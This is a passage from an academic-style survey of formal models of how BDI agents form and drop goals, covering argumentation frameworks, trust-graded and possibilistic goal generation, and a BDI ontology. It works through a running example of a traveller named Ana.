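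With that correction, the account implies that Ana's promise, while it stands, gives her a reason to be in Paris and also excludes her reasons for spending Friday elsewhere, such as an invitation from her sister. When the organisers release her, she loses her reason to travel and can consider the invitation again. This is an advantage over the earlier logics, which dealt only with the goal she loses and could not represent the goals that return.

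### Arguing about beliefs, desires and plans

Formal argumentation handles defeated defeaters more systematically. In Phan Minh Dung's standard approach, a set of arguments is acceptable if none of its members attacks another and the set counterattacks every argument that attacks one of them. An argument can therefore recover from an attack when another argument defeats its attacker. An acceptable set is called a preferred extension if no larger acceptable set contains it, and there may be several.

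*An Argumentation-Based Approach for Practical Reasoning* (Rahwan and Amgoud, 2006) applies this approach using separate systems for arguing about beliefs, desires and plans. The agent has rules for generating desires and rules for planning. According to an outline of the paper, *Notes from 'An Argumentation-based Approach for Practical Reasoning'* (2007), arguments for beliefs have a level of certainty, and "explanatory" arguments for desires have a force.

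Ana might have an explanatory argument for her desire to be in Paris, based on her belief that her talk is on, which she formed from the conference website. An email cancelling the talk gives her a belief argument that attacks this explanatory argument. If no other argument defeats the one based on the email, her desire is no longer justified. Arguments about plans concern how to achieve the desires that remain justified. Rahwan and Amgoud compare arguments using the worth of the desires and the cost of the resources, so an expensive flight can count against a plan without removing the desire behind it. Their approach treats the talk and the fare separately, unlike the desirability ordering of Souza and colleagues.

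In *A constrained argumentation system for practical reasoning*, Amgoud, Devred and Lagasquie-Schiex (2008) object to systems that settle desires and plans in separate steps. A later version of the paper explains that an agent may accept a desire it cannot achieve at the expense of one that is both justified and feasible. Suppose Ana would rather give her talk in Paris than visit her sister, and cannot do both on Friday. She compares the two desires and rejects the visit, which she could have made, before finding that she has no way of getting to Paris.

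Their alternative computes intentions in a single step, as a consistent subset of desires that are both justified and feasible. A desire is justified if it holds as things currently stand, and feasible if some plan would achieve it. This avoids the wasted Friday, but it does not by itself explain why an agent keeps an intention after choosing it.

### The four stages as arguments

Castelfranchi and Paglieri's model has more steps still, and Morveli-Espinoza, Possebom and colleagues (2019), in *Argumentation-based intention formation process*, used arguments to formalise it. Morveli-Espinoza, Possebom and Tacla (2020), in *Argumentation-Based Agents that Explain Their Decisions*, then gave such agents a way to explain which goals they adopt. Each stage has its own rules:

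| Stage | Rule | Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | beliefs ⇒ goal | The talk is on, so she wants to be in Paris |
| Evaluation | beliefs ⇒ not goal | Nothing can get her there by Friday, so she cannot pursue the goal |
| Deliberation | no incompatibility → chosen; most valuable → chosen | Nothing conflicts with going, or going matters most |
| Checking | has a plan and its conditions hold → executive | She has a plan to take the train, and trains are running |

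The programmer writes the activation and evaluation rules, while the rules for deliberation and checking are the same for every agent. Evaluation rules produce only arguments against goals, so a goal passes that stage unless the agent accepts one. This preserves Castelfranchi and Paglieri's idea that a goal can depend on the absence of a belief.

Arguments for beliefs can attack each other or the arguments that move a goal forward. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues use "undercut" for an attack on a premise, whereas Pollock's undercutting defeater attacks the link between the premises and the conclusion rather than the premises themselves.

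Their example is a rescue robot that has found a man with an open arm fracture. Under its rules, a fracture normally means a severe injury, a fractured arm normally does not, and an open fracture always does. A severe injury activates the goal of taking the man to hospital, and an injury that is not severe activates the goal of sending him to a shelter. The published result is a single preferred extension, in which he goes to hospital. But the listed attacks between "severe" and "not severe" run in both directions, which produces a second, in which he goes to the shelter. The published result does follow if rules that allow exceptions cannot attack the argument from the open fracture, which is probably the intention.

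At the evaluation stage, the robot believes that the hospital has no bed for the man. It also believes that new beds have arrived, which normally means that one is available. This time there are two preferred extensions by the paper's count, and the robot chooses the one with a bed because the other would block its goal. This is close to wishful thinking. Boella and colleagues let goals help select beliefs only after comparing the outcomes in each possible situation, but the robot does not consider what will happen to the man if there is no bed.

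The objection from Amgoud and colleagues also applies to these agents, because they deliberate before checking whether they have a plan. An agent can therefore reject rival goals in favour of the most valuable one, then find that it has no means of achieving it.

### Explanations from stored arguments

BOID agents stored their conclusions as intentions but did not keep the reasons for them. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues give each goal a memory that records every status the goal has reached or failed to reach, and the arguments that decided the outcome. A complete explanation contains all the relevant arguments and the attacks between them, while a partial explanation contains only the arguments the agent accepted. If the robot is asked why it took the man to hospital, it can cite his open fracture. A complete explanation also includes the rejected argument that a broken arm is not severe.

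A complete explanation is more useful than a partial one for studying support, because one can delete a belief from it and work out whether the goal would still have passed. A partial explanation omits the rejected arguments, some of which might succeed if the deleted belief had been blocking them.

In *Goal Reasoning and Explanations Generation in BDI-extended Agents*, by Morveli-Espinoza, Nieves and colleagues, the memory corresponds to a distinction Castelfranchi and Paglieri made between two ways beliefs support a goal. Beliefs justify each change in the goal's status over time, and they leave a trace that the agent can consult later. This version also adds a cancelled status and lists conditions that move a goal out of its current status, such as its deactivation or the agent running out of a set number of reasoning cycles.

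*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) instead explains single actions, using a given tree of goals. The answer to "why did you do X?" may cite desires, beliefs and "valuings", which record that the agent preferred one option to another. Ana might reply that she wanted to be in Paris, that trains were running, and that she preferred a cheap journey to a quick one. The method separates beliefs that explain why she was *able* to take the train from those that explain why she *chose* it. Because the tree is given, the desires in an explanation go no higher than its top goal. If that goal is being in Paris, those desires do not include the talk.

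### Ana's argument graph

Suppose Ana also has a friend in Paris whom she would travel to see. In the diagram, each line on the right is a separate argument, and "x" marks an attack by a piece of news.

```
cancellation --x--> [A1] talk is on             => be in Paris
                    [A2] friend is in Paris     => be in Paris

strike --------x--> [C1] train plan, trains run   => ready to go
                    [C2] plane plan, flights run  => ready to go
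```

The strike defeats C1 but neither argument for being in Paris, so Ana keeps the goal. She is ready to pursue it by plane if she already has a plan for flying. The cancellation defeats A1. If A1 was her only argument, nothing activates the goal, and she gives it up in the version with a cancelled status. If she also has A2, she still goes. Both answers follow from rules the modeller wrote before the news, and the reasons for the goal are recorded with it.

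The graph also shows how beliefs combine, which the labels in the four-stage model did not. Two arguments with one premise each represent independent support, where either belief is enough. A single argument with both premises represents joint support, where Ana would travel only if the talk were on *and* her friend were there, so losing either belief would defeat the argument. If seeing her friend is only a welcome extra, the modeller leaves it out of the activation rules.

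The argument that the talk is cancelled must still defeat any counterarguments. If the conference website still lists the talk after an email has announced its cancellation, Ana may have one preferred extension in which the talk is on and another in which it is off. An agent that follows the rescue robot's policy would choose the extension in which the talk is on and pack a bag.

Means are harder to connect with ends because activation rules can have only beliefs as premises. The goal of being in Paris therefore cannot be a reason for the goal of taking the train. The modeller can either include the train journey in a plan, as in the diagram, or treat it as a separate goal and repeat the premise about the talk.

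The graph also does not represent Ana's decision to go. A goal that conflicts with nothing is automatically chosen, and it becomes an intention once she has a plan whose conditions hold. The jazz club is therefore a problem here, as it was for Castelfranchi and Paglieri's definitions, because she can satisfy every rule while still wondering whether to visit it. The arguments don't define what it means to have a goal either. "Be in Paris" is a label that a rule can produce, and no law relates it to a goal such as "be in Paris and give the talk". Ana therefore need not intend to be tired, but only because nothing follows from a goal unless the programmer adds a rule for it.

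### Desires that vary with trust

Under Castelfranchi and Paglieri's model, even a rumour that the organisers might cancel the talk seemed to end Ana's goal, because she no longer believed outright that the talk was on. A graded account can let the goal weaken instead. *Goal Generation with Relevant and Trusted Beliefs* (da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi, 2008) extends earlier work based on Rahwan and Amgoud's system by giving each belief a degree of trust between 0 and 1. The degree for "not b" is 1 minus the degree for b.

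Their desire rules can have beliefs and other desires as premises. The agent ranks the beliefs in a rule by relevance to the desire and sets a threshold of trust. A belief counts only if it reaches the threshold and no other belief in the rule is more relevant. The strength of a desire then comes from two steps:

- A rule is as strong as the weakest of the beliefs that count and the desires among its premises. If no belief counts, its strength is 0.
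- A desire is as strong as the strongest rule for it.

When an agent receives news from a source it trusts to degree α, its trust in a belief b changes from B(b) to B(b)(1 − α) + α if the news confirms b, and to B(b)(1 − α) if the news contradicts b.

Ana's case needs two rules. If the talk is on, she wants to be in Paris. If she wants to be in Paris and trains are running, she wants to take the train. Suppose she begins with full trust in both beliefs and has a threshold of 0.5. Starting from that point each time, different news has these effects:

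| News | Trust in the source | Desire to be in Paris | Desire to take the train |
|---|---|---|---|
| The talk may be off | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The organisers have cancelled the talk | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No trains are running | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rumour reduces Ana's trust in the talk to 1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.7, and both desires weaken as a result. The other rows give the right answers to the cancellation and strike tests. Because a desire can be a premise, Ana's wish to take the train disappears along with her wish to be in Paris, without the modeller having to mention the talk twice. In most of the earlier logics, the modeller had to add that dependence by hand.

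This method has no inertia, however, so Ana's desire rises and falls with every piece of news. Each report counts as new evidence, so hearing the same rumour three times would reduce her desire to about 0.34, or to 0 once her threshold is applied. The method also doesn't add reasons together. If the talk and her friend each give her a desire of 0.4 by separate rules, her desire is still 0.4.

Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi's example of a surgeon shows a more serious problem. Her rule is to operate if the patient is in danger of death, is not allergic to the anaesthetic, is not extremely anaemic and is not a child. Danger and allergy are equally relevant, and both are more relevant than the other two conditions. The surgeon is sure of the danger, and a nurse whom she trusts to degree 0.8 reports an allergy. Only fully trusted beliefs meet her threshold, so only the danger counts and her desire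 to operate has degree 1.

da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi defend this result because the patient would die without the operation. But the surgeon would reach the same conclusion if she were *certain* of the allergy. Her trust in "not allergic" would then be 0, which is below any threshold, so the condition would drop out of the calculation. As defined, strong evidence against a condition can make an agent ignore the condition when it ought to block the desire.

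### A possibilistic asymmetry thesis

In 2010, da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi, in *Belief-Goal Relationships in Possibilistic Goal Generation*, moved from isolated beliefs to possible worlds. Each world has a degree of possibility and a degree of utility, both between 0 and 1, and at least one world is fully possible. For any proposition p:

- the possibility of p is the highest possibility of any world where p is true;
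- the agent's belief in p is 1 minus the possibility of "not p";
- the agent's desire for p is the lowest utility of any world where p is true.

A world's utility is the strength of the strongest rule whose conclusion is true in that world. A rule is as strong as the weaker of its belief condition and its desire condition.

Their example is Dr Gent, who has submitted a paper to a conference in Lisbon. If the paper is accepted, he wants to pay the registration fee. If it is accepted and his co-author, Dr Flaky, is unavailable, he wants to go and present it himself. The programme chair, whom he trusts completely, tells him the paper has been accepted. Flaky then says he cannot go, but he often changes his mind, so Gent trusts him only to degree 0.75.

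| Desire | Belief condition | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| To register | accepted: 1 | 1 |
| To present the paper | accepted and Flaky unavailable: min(1, 0.75) | 0.75 |
| To have a flight and a hotel | accepted: 1, combined with the desire to present: 0.75 | 0.75 |

(The first two rules also contain an empty desire condition. The example treats it as fully met, although the definition would give it degree 0.)

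An agent's goals are a set of desires that the agent considers jointly possible. The agent finds the highest level of possibility, γ, at which it can have any goals, then picks the most strongly desired set at that level. Here γ is 1, and Gent's only goal is to register. The definition would equally allow him the goals of registering and presenting the paper, since he can do both and adding a desire never lowers a set's value. The published algorithm leaves out presenting the paper because it stops at the least specific goal with the highest value.

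The asymmetry thesis, as Rao and Georgeff applied it to goals, forbids an agent to pursue what it believes to be false but lets it pursue what it does not believe to be true. The possibilistic version makes the ban a matter of degree:

if p is a goal, then B(¬p) ≤ 1 − γ

The whole set of goals has a possibility of at least γ, so each goal p in it does too. The agent's belief in "not p" is 1 minus the possibility of p, and therefore cannot exceed 1 − γ. The other half of the thesis also holds, because an agent can have p as a goal without believing p to any positive degree.

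An agent's other desires then determine how much doubt it can have about a goal before dropping it. Suppose Ana wants to arrive by train to degree 1, and a rumour of a strike has reduced the possibility of this to 0.7. If she wants nothing else, γ falls to 0.7 and she keeps the goal, with a belief of 0.3 that she will fail. If she also wants, to degree 0.1, to pay a phone bill, which is fully possible, then γ is 1, and any doubt about arriving by train rules it out as a goal. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi describe their agents as pragmatic and risk-averse, but few people would abandon a conference talk because they were less sure of reaching it than of paying a phone bill.

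The formalism passes the tiredness test, but only indirectly. Ana does not desire to be tired, because some worlds where she is tired have no utility for her. But the strength of a desire is the lowest utility among the worlds where it is satisfied, so she wants "to arrive by train and be tired" at least as much as she wants to arrive by train. In general, an agent that wants p also wants p combined with any misfortune compatible with it. The definition alone would allow such combinations as goals, but the algorithm excludes them because it favors less specific goals.

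### Links between beliefs, desires and intentions

The BDI Ontology of Zuppiroli and colleagues records support directly. An ontology in this sense is a formal vocabulary of classes and relations, with axioms that software can use to draw inferences from stored data. Beliefs "motivate" desires and "support" intentions, and intentions "fulfil" desires. Five of the axioms concern these links:

| Axiom | Literal meaning |
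|---|---|
| Belief ⊑ ∃motivates.Desire | Every belief motivates at least one desire |
| Belief ⊑ ∃supports.Intention | Every belief supports at least one intention |
| Desire ⊑ ∃isMotivatedBy.Belief | At least one belief motivates every desire |
| Intention ⊑ ∃isSupportedBy.Belief | At least one belief supports every intention |
| Intention ⊑ ∃fulfils.Desire | Every intention fulfils at least one desire |

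Read literally, the first two are much too strong. Ana's belief that the journey will tire her would have to motivate a desire and support an intention, and an agent with no intentions could have no beliefs. If the data contained no such desire, software would infer that an unrecorded one exists rather than report an error, because ontologies of this kind treat missing data as unknown. The intended meaning was probably that whatever a belief motivates is a desire. That would need ∀ in place of ∃, and the ontology does use ∀ elsewhere, for instance to require that every part of a belief be a belief.

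The third axiom is more plausible, because it applies Castelfranchi and Paglieri's postulate to desires. The last axiom conflicts with Castelfranchi's later view that an intention can come from a duty. Even if Ana keeps her promise reluctantly, the ontology requires her intention to fulfil a desire.

Zuppiroli and colleagues also tested whether including the ontology in a prompt helps the language model GPT-4o detect inconsistencies. In two of nine tests, the model flagged problems that it had not flagged without the ontology. One of these was not a real contradiction, since a person can use a phone to buy water filters while at work. The researchers present the experiment only as a proof of feasibility.

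The ontology can link Ana's beliefs about the talk and about her friend to her desire to be in Paris. The two links look the same whether either belief would be enough or she needs both. Support from the absence of a belief is even harder to record, because Ana may believe that Paris is unreachable even if the database has no record of it.

The ontology gives each mental state a period of validity, and a mental process can create, change or suppress a state. When the organisers cancel the talk, the modeller can end Ana's belief on that date and add a process that suppresses her desire. A query would then show what she believed and wanted before the news, and how this changed. But no axiom ends a desire when the belief that motivated it ends. If the modeller updates only the belief, the database will still list her desire to be in Paris as current.
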